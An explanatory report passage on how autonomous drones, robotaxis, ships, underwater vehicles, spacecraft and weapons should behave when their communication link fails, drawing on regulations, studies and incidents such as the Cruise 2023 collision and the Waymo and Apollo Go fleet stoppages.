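The small percentages depend heavily on the shape of the reaction-time distribution. When Dean and colleagues substituted a normal distribution with the same average and a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the share that missed a three-minute deadline fell from 2.6% to nearly zero. The average reaction time is therefore of little use for judging the slowest controllers, who matter most here. The data also came from a warning based on transponder code 7600, which means radio failure, because the dedicated lost-link code did not yet exist.

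In the model, a controller who notices the lost link already knows what the aircraft will do next. In practice, somebody may have to find the planned route and pass it to the controller. In the FAA's second study, Thompson and colleagues measured how this affects controllers of high-altitude traffic. Ten controllers each worked through 14 scenarios, 12 of which tested different delays and ways of delivering the route. They received the new route 1 or 4 minutes after the aircraft signalled the lost link. The aircraft then turned onto that route 2 or 4 minutes later.

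The way the route arrived made the biggest difference. Controllers had to enter it into their system so that it could alert neighbouring sectors.

| How the route arrived | Average time until the controller finished entering it | Effectiveness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The remote pilot read it out by radio | 228 seconds | 5.0 |
| A supervisor handed over a printed sheet | 110 seconds | 5.6 |
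| It appeared on the controller's screen, ready to accept | 63 seconds | 8.8 |

When the aircraft turned after 2 minutes, a controller who took the average time to enter a spoken route would finish nearly 2 minutes after the turn. The route had seven parts, and reading it out and checking it tied up a radio channel that other pilots needed. In this study, a working voice link made the controller's job harder. Automatic delivery could also fail. One controller never entered the new route because he did not notice the small marker on the screen.

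Thompson and colleagues suggest giving controllers the route within 2 minutes, although controllers could tolerate a wait of 4, and recommend at least another 4 minutes before the aircraft turns. The controllers' ratings only partly support the recommended delay before the turn. With the longer warning, they rated themselves higher on resolving the lost link safely but rated the overall safety of the traffic slightly lower. The entry times are stronger evidence, since nearly all controllers needed 7 minutes or less but the slowest took more than 10.

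These delays add up. Suppose an aircraft waits 4 minutes before declaring the link lost, the default in ICAO's paper for flight away from airports. The controller then waits 4 minutes for the route and has 4 more before the turn. At 160 knots, the aircraft covers about 59 km in those 12 minutes. A 12-minute wait is acceptable on a clear route with plenty of fuel, but it would be a poor rule for an aircraft heading towards a storm.

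Controllers also need to know when the waiting period started. Access 5 gives the example of an aircraft that continues for five minutes and then returns to base. If the controller doesn't know when the five minutes began, they have to move all nearby aircraft out of the way as a precaution. Thompson and colleagues avoided this problem by having the aircraft turn at a named point on its route, so controllers knew where it would turn and could enter the new route straight away. However, if an aircraft lost its link just before that point, controllers would have little warning. A rule could require the aircraft to turn at the first named point at least four minutes ahead, as long as controllers could tell which point that was.

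### The Part 108 proposal for low-flying drones

Most small drones never join this kind of traffic. On 7 August 2025, the FAA and the US Transportation Security Administration proposed adding a Part 108 to the aviation regulations (90 FR 38212) to cover drones flying beyond their operators' sight, mostly at low altitude. In early December 2026, the final rule was still under review and not yet in force.

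The law firm Pillsbury's summary, *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*, says that drone operators would have to ensure reliable communications and have procedures for lost links. They would have to fly at or below 400 feet and get FAA approval for each area they intend to use, including its boundaries and its take-off and landing zones. Other airspace users would then know roughly where to expect a drone, although an approved area is much less precise than a published arrival route.

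According to DLA Piper (2025), the proposal would also have a "flight coordinator" send high-level commands through an automated system instead of flying the drone by hand. Industry groups objected that this effectively rules out traditional pilot control. If the link to such a drone failed, the coordinator would lose the ability to change its plan rather than manual control of its flight.

Operators would have to report losses of control and unplanned landings, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. If they also recorded every lost link, regulators could work out how often fallback actions fail.

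Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* criticizes the proposal for requiring "adequate communications coverage" without setting a technical threshold, and suggests keeping the command link available more than 99% of the time. That would be easier to check, but it still allows up to 36 seconds of outage per hour. Thirty-six one-second gaps might never trigger a fallback rule, while a single 36-second gap would outlast a 30-second decision time. A useful threshold would also limit the length of each outage.

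## Stopping as the fallback for driverless cars

A car can stop within a few seconds almost anywhere, so engineers usually make stopping the fallback action for a driverless car. Whether the stop reduces risk depends on where the car comes to rest, what is behind it and how many other cars stop at the same time.

### The minimal risk condition

Under SAE J3016, the minimal risk condition is the "stable, stopped condition" that ends a trip early. Either a person or the automated driving system may bring the car to it. Other documents define the minimal risk manoeuvre, the movement that gets the car there. A 2022 EU regulation, quoted by Brettin and colleagues, describes the manoeuvre as minimising risk by "stopping the vehicle in a safe condition". A 2020 ISO technical report describes it as the system's ability to move between normal operation and minimal risk conditions.

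UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways and similar roads with a driver in the seat. The car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, defined as "a procedure aimed at minimising risks in traffic", if the driver does not respond to a request to take over or if there is a severe failure.

A car that stops just beyond a blind bend may have taken its best option and still be in serious danger, so "minimal" risk is not necessarily low risk. Brettin and colleagues therefore avoid calling the end state safe.

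| Manoeuvre | What the car must be able to do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brake | It may leave its lane on a bend, and traffic behind may hit it |
| Stop in lane | Brake and follow the lane | It blocks the lane, and traffic behind may hit it |
| Pull over | Find a free space at the roadside and cross to it | It may hit somebody on the way, such as a cyclist |
| Leave the road | Drive on to an exit, car park or depot | It spends longer in traffic with whatever fault set off the fallback |

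A straight stop needs the least equipment but can cause a crash. Suppose a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the limit that Regulation 157 normally sets for the manoeuvre. A human driver following 15 metres behind at the same speed reacts after 1.5 seconds, brakes equally hard and hits the driverless car at a relative speed of about 22 km/h. If the driver braked at 6 metres per second squared instead, they would stop about 2 metres short of it.

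In an earlier simulation, several members of Brettin's team varied the car's braking and the following driver's reaction time. They concluded that straight-line braking can be unsafe even when the car brakes no harder than a human would. They also cite BSI Flex 1886, a 2023 British guide to remote vehicle operation, according to which stopping in a straight line is "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in ...".

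### What a lost link changes

A car that needs no help from a remote assistant can keep driving without a connection, although the company can't send it new instructions and passengers can't reach customer support.

Losing contact is a bigger problem for a car that is waiting for an answer from a remote assistant. According to Waymo (2026), its cars are designed to treat a junction where the traffic light has lost power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go, and wait for the reply. If the link failed during that wait, the car would presumably stay there until contact returned, another rule took effect or somebody came to collect it.

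A remotely steered car needs a fallback almost immediately after losing contact. A three-second decision time, which might suit a small drone, would let the car travel 42 metres at 50 km/h with nobody steering.

SAE J3016 does not settle what a car should do after losing the link to its remote driver. It requires a fallback when a system failure affects driving or when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. Brettin and colleagues point out that the standard exempts a link lost during remote driving, even though this looks like a system failure, and refers instead to "failure mitigation", with stopping in lane as an example. The standard treats failure mitigation as different from reaching a minimal risk condition. Leaving the design conditions doesn't fit as a trigger either, because a car that needed a remote driver at roadworks had already left them when the link failed.

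### Allowing remote operation only where the car can still stop

Brettin and colleagues would require the car to be able to stop adequately without help, for both remote driving and remote assistance. Mobile coverage would still affect how often trips end early, but safety would no longer depend on coverage.

The paper's example is a highway with a speed limit of 80 km/h. The automated driving system can drive on it in dry weather. In rain the system cannot, but the car can still bring itself to a controlled stop, so a remote operator may take over. In snow the car cannot stop itself reliably, so nobody may drive it remotely, even with a strong signal. An authority might therefore approve the car for summer but not for winter.

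When the automated system approaches the limit of its own operating conditions, it can hand over to the remote operator as planned or begin a stop while still within them, but it might also fail to detect the limit. A remote operator who reaches the limit of the wider operating conditions can hand control back or let the car stop, but might also miss the limit or deliberately drive past it. Brettin and colleagues advise against deliberately exceeding the limit, but leave open possible exceptions, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster.

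The proposal depends on detecting in time that the car is about to leave its permitted conditions. Rain becomes heavy gradually, and if delay fluctuates around a limit such as 250 milliseconds, the car could move in and out of its permitted conditions every few seconds. Brettin and colleagues leave this switching problem to future work.

They considered several cheaper ways to handle a disconnection:

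- **Letting the automated driving system stop the car.** This is the obvious choice, but a system that cannot drive through roadworks may not be able to stop safely there either.
- **Simple braking or driver-assistance functions.** Engineers designed driver-assistance functions for a supervising driver, and the disconnection removes that person.
- **A fallback trajectory.** While the link works, the automated system offers the remote assistant a choice of manoeuvres. It could also plan a path to follow if the link fails.

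Brettin and colleagues doubt the fallback trajectory because the system offers those choices so that a person can supervise the car and stop it if necessary, and nobody can do either after a disconnection. A construction worker may also have stepped into the path since it was planned a few seconds earlier. The objection is fair if the car follows the path blindly, but weaker if the car can still detect obstacles and brake for them. Brettin and colleagues did not test that version.

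Other researchers have suggested a "free corridor", in which the remote driver keeps enough clear road ahead for the car to brake to a stop by itself. If the car takes half a second to detect the failure and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the corridor must be about 13 metres long at 30 km/h and 31 metres at 50 km/h. This protects whatever is in front of the car but not the driver behind it.

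Brettin and colleagues prefer a dedicated system whose only task is to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. This contradicts ISO 23793-1, the 2024 standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, which makes them a function of the automated driving system. The dedicated system would also be hard to build, because it would have to work in the conditions that the main system's designers had excluded. Brettin and colleagues concede that it would count as SAE Level 4, the level at which a car needs no human to fall back on. Companies often turn to remote operation to avoid that difficulty. The task would be narrower, though, since the system would only have to stop the car, not finish the trip.

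The proposal is a concept with a worked example, and nobody has yet demonstrated such a system on a road. One member of the team works for Vay, which operates remotely driven cars and could benefit from a safety case that does not require a guaranteed connection, but the argument about disconnection holds regardless.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A fallback manoeuvre can injure someone even when the link to the operator is working. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

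The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the collision for Cruise. They found that the software had mistaken it for a side impact, and the rule for a side impact was to move out of traffic. Pulling over is often better than blocking a lane, but in this case the car did not recognise that a person was underneath it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so the cars would stay stopped after a similar crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

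A driverless car sometimes needs to move after a collision, for example if it has stopped on a railway crossing. Before it moves, its software should have good evidence that nobody is in the way or underneath the car. If the software lacks that evidence, a person should check.

### Three fleet-wide stoppages

Between December 2025 and July 2026, large groups of robotaxis stopped in traffic on three occasions. A lost link is the likely cause of only one, and the company involved has not confirmed that cause.

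On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. However, some cars first sent requests for confirmation to remote assistants, who received more than they could handle.

According to Waymo's January 2026 filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, traffic lights began to fail around noon, and the cars had few problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above the usual level and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at dark junctions. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park cars or call them back to depots. It resumed most service the next day.

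Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met California's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car stands for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says the total may include ordinary waits in traffic, and it would have to review each stop to tell whether the car needed help.

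*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the city's transport authority (SFCTA), reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because it counts each stop as a separate car. It also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. At two minutes each, the stops add up to at least 53 hours. The true total is unknown because Waymo declined to say at a city hearing in March 2026 how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

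The December stoppage was an overload, which can develop quickly. Suppose 40 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 80 a minute. If 800 cars each send a request every 20 minutes, 40 requests arrive per minute and few cars wait. If dark traffic lights make each moving car send a request after 5 minutes of driving, 160 requests a minute arrive at first, and a queue forms. The queue stops growing when about 400 cars are standing still, because the 400 still moving send only 80 requests a minute. Each car then waits about 5 minutes for an answer.

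These numbers are invented, and Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many assistants it had per car. In this example, doubling the number of assistants or halving the number of requests would clear most of the queue. Waymo's main fixes reduce the requests. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. A Waymo manager said at the hearing that cars that receive the blackout message don't need to contact an assistant at dark lights at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

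But if a power cut also disabled the mobile network, cars that had not yet received the message about the blackout could neither receive it nor request help. A car might still detect the blackout by passing several unlit traffic lights in a row.

On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars got stuck again in San Francisco, this time in traffic after a fireworks show. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of cars were stranded in and around the Presidio, a large park near the Golden Gate Bridge. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that people nearby said some cars stood still for up to 20 minutes, and that clearing the cars took several hours.

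Waymo blamed extreme congestion. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo also confirmed that some cars had run out of battery and needed towing, but didn't confirm how many. A waiting car still uses energy. If its computers, sensors and heating draw 3 kilowatts, a car with 9 kilowatt-hours left can wait for three hours, after which no remote command can move it. A fallback rule for cars therefore needs an energy condition, as one for aircraft does.

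Many people in the area lost mobile phone service that night, so the cars may have lost their links too, but nobody has confirmed this. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC7 that a car without communications cannot get help. He added that Waymo had a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. Waymo promised to apply what it learned but did not announce a specific fix.

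The third stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service owned by the technology company Baidu, stopped on main roads and stayed there. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary column on a Chinese news site, estimates that 80 to 100 cars stopped. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road, and several cars hit stopped robotaxis from behind. Police reported no injuries.

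The column attributes the stoppage to the cars losing contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which made each car stop where it was. This is plausible, and a customer service agent told one passenger there was a network fault. But the police's preliminary finding was only "system failure", and FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) notes that Baidu had still not published the cause or its fixes. The service restarted in August, but only in some outlying districts.

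If the column is right, the lost-link rule worked as written and still produced a bad result. The cars stopped, but some stopped in the lanes of an urban expressway at night, where drivers behind them would not expect it. A car with working sensors and software could probably have driven on to the next exit.

### When many cars stop for the same reason

Engineers usually assess a fallback action one car at a time. Suppose each of 800 cars spends 0.1% of its working time stopped in a traffic lane. If the stops are independent, fewer than one car is stopped on average, and the chance of finding six or more stopped at once is about 1 in 5,000. Suppose one shared failure a year also stops all 800 for an hour. If the cars operate around the clock, each car's stopped time rises only from 0.1% to 0.11%, so a safety target based on the average car would barely reflect the hour when all 800 were stopped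 at once.

Driverless cars from one company are especially prone to stopping at the same time because they share software, remote assistants and often a mobile network. If the network fails, every car using it starts its decision time in the same second and then takes the same action. Human drivers also slow down at a dark traffic light, but they don't all wait for instructions from the same group of people.

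Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some of the robotaxis in the December stoppage were blocking one another. Someone may have to free one car before the car behind it can move, which is difficult if the software and the remote assistants treat each car separately. An assistant who handles requests in order of arrival could spend time on cars that are still blocked.

Cars that block a street also delay other people, including emergency crews. SFCTA reports that on 20 December at least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Such emergencies are likely to coincide with a mass stoppage, because one event can disable traffic lights, overload assistants and leave people needing ambulances.

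Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the December stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That supports planning for the whole fleet. A company could suspend rides when requests start to rise, which Waymo's new alerts might allow, or have stopped cars clear junctions before it answers less urgent requests. When Waymo did suspend its service, it told cars to pull over and then returned them to depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. Those instructions depended on a working link, so cars would need to have rules for a network failure already stored on board. For example, a car that could still drive might continue past the junction and away from any fire station before stopping.

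### Requirements and replies

Several regulators require an automatic stop but leave most of its design to the manufacturer. Germany's road traffic law requires an autonomous car to put itself into a state that minimises risk when it reaches its limits or develops a relevant fault. Under a separate ordinance, a remote operator then assesses the situation. Germany also began to allow remotely driven cars in 2025. Brettin and colleagues note that the regulation for these cars requires a minimal risk manoeuvre but does not specify in detail how it should work.

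UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before it starts the stopping manoeuvre, and to switch on its hazard lights. The regulation is written for cars with a driver in the seat, so it does not cover a driverless car waiting for a remote assistant. UN negotiators scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation that would include cars without a driver.

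China has the clearest wording on lost links. According to the 凤凰网 column, drafters of a mandatory national standard finished a version for approval in June 2026. Under that version, if communication becomes unstable or remote assistance fails, the automated system must choose a reasonable response by itself and may not leave the problem to the remote assistant. The text does not rule out a stop in lane, so much depends on what inspectors accept as reasonable. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China also suspended robotaxi permits for several months after Wuhan, then allowed them again in July.

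California's DMV required a communication link to a remote operator in its 2018 rules for testing cars without a driver. The state's Public Utilities Commission later required reports on stoppage events. Since July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has let emergency officials send a company an electronic boundary around an incident. The company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. This would help during a fire or after a crash, but a car without a link would not receive the order.

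The Commission asked Waymo whether the December stoppage raised safety issues that new rules should address. Waymo said it did not, because the cars had handled most dark traffic lights correctly and the company had already made improvements. At the hearing in March, Waymo apologised for the disruption and agreed with city officials that first responders should not have to move its cars.

After the July gridlock, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state for rules on driverless cars at major events and in emergencies. He wanted companies to prove beforehand that they could keep traffic moving, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). Waymo answered that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl. The president of the city's Board of Supervisors went further and pressed for rules that could ban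 Waymo's cars during major events, though he said the cars were only one of several causes of the gridlock.

In November 2026, California regulators barred Waymo from freeways after incidents including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo then recalled its cars over how they handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. Police had directed traffic at some junctions during the December power cut, so a car that crosses more decisively when the traffic lights are out must also recognise an officer standing in the junction.

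Waymo also paused its San Francisco service that month after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). It announced another pause before the next storms, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. Keeping cars off the road prevents a mass stoppage, but the company needs some warning to do so. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that robotaxis would respond properly to an earthquake, which could cut power, damage roads and take down the mobile network within the same minute.

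## Where neither returning nor stopping is safe

A drone can often fly home, and a car can usually stop. But a ship that stops may still be in the way of other ships, and an underwater vehicle that surfaces may hit ice. Most spacecraft have nowhere to return to. If an opponent has cut the link, returning may be what the opponent wants. A fallback rule for these settings must account for where the machine is and why the link failed.

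### Ships

A ship drifts after its engine stops. A 1.5-knot current carries it 6 nautical miles (11 km) in four hours. If it stops in a shipping lane, a vessel following 2 nautical miles behind at 20 knots reaches it in six minutes.

The international collision regulations (COLREG) still apply to the stopped ship. A drifting ship counts as under way, so it must keep a lookout and give way where the rules require. Other ships normally keep clear of a vessel "not under command", meaning one that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of exceptional circumstances. A ship with a working engine, rudder and collision-avoidance software would hardly qualify just because it has lost contact with its operators ashore. A remotely steered ship without such software might qualify, but it would have to switch on the warning lights automatically.

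Anchoring stops the drift if the water is shallow enough. However, under the regulations, ships must avoid anchoring as far as practicable in a traffic separation scheme, where they travel in one-way lanes.

On 21 May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the first global safety code for autonomous ships. The code, which appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships and is voluntary for now. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

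Under the code, each ship has an operating envelope that includes the area it may sail in, the traffic and weather it can handle, and the connection it needs. The code distinguishes several conditions, with examples below for a cargo ship with nobody on board.

| Condition in the code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded state | Something has departed from normal, but the ship can still operate within its envelope | One of two satellite links fails |
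| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope and has entered a state defined in advance | Both links fail, and the ship follows a stored route to a waiting area |
| Contingency plan | The ship has gone beyond the fallback state | The engine fails on the way to the waiting area |
| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its envelope and not in a fallback state | The ship sails on with no link and no rule for losing it |

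A lost link doesn't automatically trigger a fallback. Under the code, operators should monitor the connection and have the ship enter a fallback state "when necessary". A ship with a crew on board might lose its link to shore but still be within its operating envelope.

Under the code, being in a fallback state "should not result in an intolerable risk", and the response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea. The code doesn't prescribe a particular fallback action, but it calls for more than one independent fallback state if the risk assessment shows a need. The ship's official record lists the conditions for entering each state, the response and, if there are several, the order of priority.

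On the open sea, for example, an operator might have the ship continue slowly along its route. In a traffic lane, the ship could follow the flow to the end of the lane and wait clear of it. Near a port, it could anchor at a spot agreed with the harbour authority. The first two options require collision avoidance that works without the link. If a ship depends on a remote person to avoid collisions, an authority could apply the rule proposed for remotely driven cars. It would then allow remote operation only where the ship can reach an acceptable end state by itself.

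The code says that anchoring equipment should work "autonomously or remotely" during fallback states. A system that drops the anchor only on a remote command would seem to comply, but it would be useless once the link failed.

NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* criticises a draft of the code for generally addressing risks to the ship's systems rather than the risks they cause. The criticism applies less to the adopted rules on fallback states, which explicitly mention other ships. But the general clause on risk assessment still names only people on board, the environment and the safety of the autonomous ship.

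### Underwater vehicles

Radio hardly travels through seawater, and sound carries little data. Randeni, Sacarny and colleagues (2022) explain in *Morpheus* that autonomous underwater vehicles therefore have to make their own decisions. They normally have no useful link to their operators, and a rule triggered by lost contact would end most missions immediately, so fallback rules for these vehicles need other triggers.

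Morpheus, a torpedo-shaped vehicle 0.9 metres long, shows what these triggers can be. Before launch, the operator loads two sets of limits. One protects the vehicle and covers maximum depth, minimum battery voltage, maximum motor current and maximum internal pressure. The crew pumps some air out of the hull beforehand, so a rise in internal pressure means a leak. The other set is specific to the mission and includes its start time, end time and, where needed, a shallower depth limit.

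A separate mission manager enforces these limits, whatever software is steering. It gives that software control of the vehicle for a fixed period, then takes control back to end the mission. If the vehicle breaks a limit, the manager switches it to a safe mode chosen for that limit. Randeni and colleagues ran Morpheus and its predecessors for hundreds of hours in the Charles River in Massachusetts, where the vehicles could presumably surface freely.

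The usual emergency response for an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is to surface. In *Eliciting expert judgement for the probability of AUV loss*, Griffiths and Trembanis (2007) describe open water away from coasts and shipping as relatively benign if the seabed is shallower than the vehicle's crush depth. There, the vehicle can rise to the surface or sink to the seabed and report its position from either.

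An abort can fail even in the open sea. Stanway (2010) reports that a team off Chile sent several acoustic abort signals to ABE, a research vehicle that normally responded by dropping its weights and rising. ABE did not respond or surface. One suggestion was that it had gone under an overhang, which could have blocked both the signal and the way up.

An ice shelf is the floating edge of an ice sheet and can extend over the sea for many kilometres. On 16 February 2005, the British research vehicle Autosub2 was lost beneath the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica. According to Griffiths and Trembanis, it was under 250 metres of ice and about 15 km from the open sea.

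*Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) concludes that an abort command and a loss of power were equally likely causes. The inquiry had to estimate the cause because it could not examine the vehicle. If it was an abort, the emergency procedure itself led to the loss, because a vehicle that tried to surface there would have ended up against the underside of the ice.

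| Likely source of the fault | Inquiry's estimate |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing or assembly | 52% |
| Maintenance | 25% |
| Design | 14% |
| Operations | 7% |
| External factors | 1% |

These percentages are expert judgements. Griffiths and Trembanis explain that the inquiry's experts met and agreed on a single answer, a method prone to groupthink. Still, the main recommendation seems sound. Strutt advises particular attention to the electrical connectors and wiring, because connections could fail or water could get in at so many places. The inquiry also found that the design team followed good engineering practice but had no formal procedure for assessing risk, which it called a major management weakness.

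Suppose a faulty sensor triggers a needless abort on one mission in 100, and the crew recovers 99 of every 100 vehicles that surface in open water. Needless aborts then cause the loss of one vehicle per 10,000 missions. Under an ice shelf, where every abort loses the vehicle, the same software and fault rate cause one loss per 100 missions.

A vehicle under the ice that still has power and can navigate should therefore head for open water, even with a fault that would justify surfacing elsewhere. Travelling 15 km at 1.5 metres per second takes about 2 hours and 45 minutes. The planner also has to replace the mission end time with an earlier turn-back time. A vehicle with 20 hours of energy and a 4-hour reserve should turn back after 8 hours, or sooner if it will face an opposing current on the way back. These measures would not have helped Autosub2 if it had lost power.

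Sea ice adds another difficulty because it drifts, at up to about 1 metre per second according to Randeni and colleagues. At that speed, a hole in the ice could move 3.6 km in an hour, so a vehicle returning to the stored coordinates would find solid ice.

Griffiths and Trembanis propose asking experts how likely each known fault is to cause the loss of a vehicle in coastal water, in open water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Loss records alone are a poor guide to this risk. Eight of the first ten Seagliders, a type of underwater glider, were lost, but only two of the next twelve were. Operators could use the experts' answers to decide which faults should trigger an abort in each setting.

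### Spacecraft

A spacecraft's usual fallback is safe mode, in which it does as little as possible while engineers on Earth work out what went wrong. A serious fault can trigger it, and so can a command-loss timer. Designs differ, but the steps are typically these:

1. The software stops the planned activities and switches off instruments and other equipment the spacecraft can do without. If the battery holds 1,000 watt-hours, it can supply a normal load of 400 watts for 2.5 hours without sunlight. Cutting the load to 150 watts extends this to 6.7 hours.
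2. The spacecraft turns its solar panels towards the Sun. Simple sensors can find the Sun even if the spacecraft no longer knows its orientation.
3. It points an antenna towards Earth, or switches to one that doesn't need accurate pointing, and waits for commands.

The choice of antenna is a compromise between beam width and signal strength. A 3-metre dish transmitting at 8.4 gigahertz, a common frequency for distant missions, has a beam less than 1 degree wide, which could easily miss Earth if the spacecraft's orientation is uncertain. A small antenna with a wide beam avoids this problem, but the signal reaching Earth might be 8,000 times weaker. A data rate of 100,000 bits per second would then drop to about 12, enough to send a few temperatures and voltages.

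Pointing a spacecraft at Earth is easier far from the Sun. Seen from Jupiter, Earth is never more than about 11 degrees from the Sun, so a spacecraft that faces the Sun also roughly faces Earth.

Safe mode works because most spacecraft can coast for days without harm. It is dangerous during a manoeuvre that the spacecraft has only one chance to complete. Suppose a probe has to fire its engine for 30 minutes to enter orbit around Mars, and a fault stops the engine after 5 minutes. If a signal takes 12 minutes each way, engineers have one minute to diagnose the fault and send a reply that arrives before the burn was due to end. A probe that waited in safe mode for instructions would probably fly past the planet. For such manoeuvres, engineers can program the spacecraft to switch to backup equipment, resume the burn, and postpone safe mode until the burn is over.

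A spacecraft with people on board can switch off less of its equipment. NASA's *HR-39*, an entry in its software engineering handbook, requires that a crewed spacecraft be able, without contact with Earth, to keep running any function whose loss would be catastrophic. For example, the spacecraft could turn off a telescope but not the cabin's air supply.

NASA also wants designers to consider cases where the crew is absent or incapacitated and the spacecraft must protect itself without help from the ground or the astronauts. Designers therefore can't treat the crew as the fallback for mission control, even though the crew may be best able to handle an unexpected fault.

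### When someone cuts the link on purpose

Engineers can estimate how often hills, weather or worn-out parts will interrupt a link. Those estimates don't apply to jamming, the deliberate use of interference to block a signal. The person jamming the link decides when and where it fails, and so when the fallback rule takes effect. Air traffic controllers want an uncrewed aircraft to behave predictably, but this also helps an opponent.

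A drone that flies straight home shows anyone watching which direction its crew is in, and it may lead them to the landing site. Landing at once may let the opponent capture the drone, and holding position uses up the battery in a place the opponent chose. If the interference also blocks satellite positioning, the drone may not be able to find its way home.

A military operator could plan a route beforehand that takes the drone to a rally point away from the crew. If the task is only to take photographs and the drone can still navigate, continuing might be better. Returning may still be the best option for a delivery company whose depot location is already public.

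The machine often can't tell why its link has failed, so it is more practical for the operator to choose a rule for each area before departure. A drone could have one rule for its home valley and another for any area where the operator expects interference.

An intruder can also take over a link without breaking it. A heartbeat test wouldn't necessarily detect this, since the intruder could keep the messages coming. Under the maritime code, there should be a separate way to shut down the communications and control of a ship's remote operations centre if somebody compromises its security. Cutting the link helps protect the ship, which then enters a fallback state or is taken over by another control station, possibly one on board. The centre may reconnect only after somebody has confirmed that it is secure.

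### Weapons that lose contact

The designer of a weapon must also decide whether it may still attack after losing its link. The main US policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves if communications degraded or failed. The rule did not forbid them from attacking a target that somebody had selected before the link failed. It also did not cover autonomous weapons, which need no link to choose a target.

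The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that edition. The independent researcher Burak Oktenli summarises one of its rules in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within its limits on time, place and other conditions, it should end the attack or get further input from its operator. A weapon that has lost its link can't get that input, so it has to end the attack. But as Oktenli describes the rule, it doesn't seem to require a weapon that is still within its limits to stop just because the link has failed.

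An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It says such weapons are becoming more important because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It emphasises the human judgement involved in authorising force before the weapon is deployed.

Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new edition of the directive had similar shortcomings to the old one. It also noted that the directive lists degraded communications among the possible causes of failure in these weapons. The definition of an autonomous weapon now refers to an "operator" instead of a "human operator", but this makes little difference because the directive defines an operator as a person.

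Oktenli's 2026 proposal is a detailed version of the argument for approving a weapon's decisions in advance. Lawyers and commanders cannot review each decision at machine speed, but they can review the engagement logic, the rules for when the software may attack, beforehand. Oktenli adds that they should also review the conditions under which a weapon loses and regains permission to attack.

The proposal has four parts:

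- For each kind of action, from navigating to attacking, the designers list what must be true before the weapon may take it.
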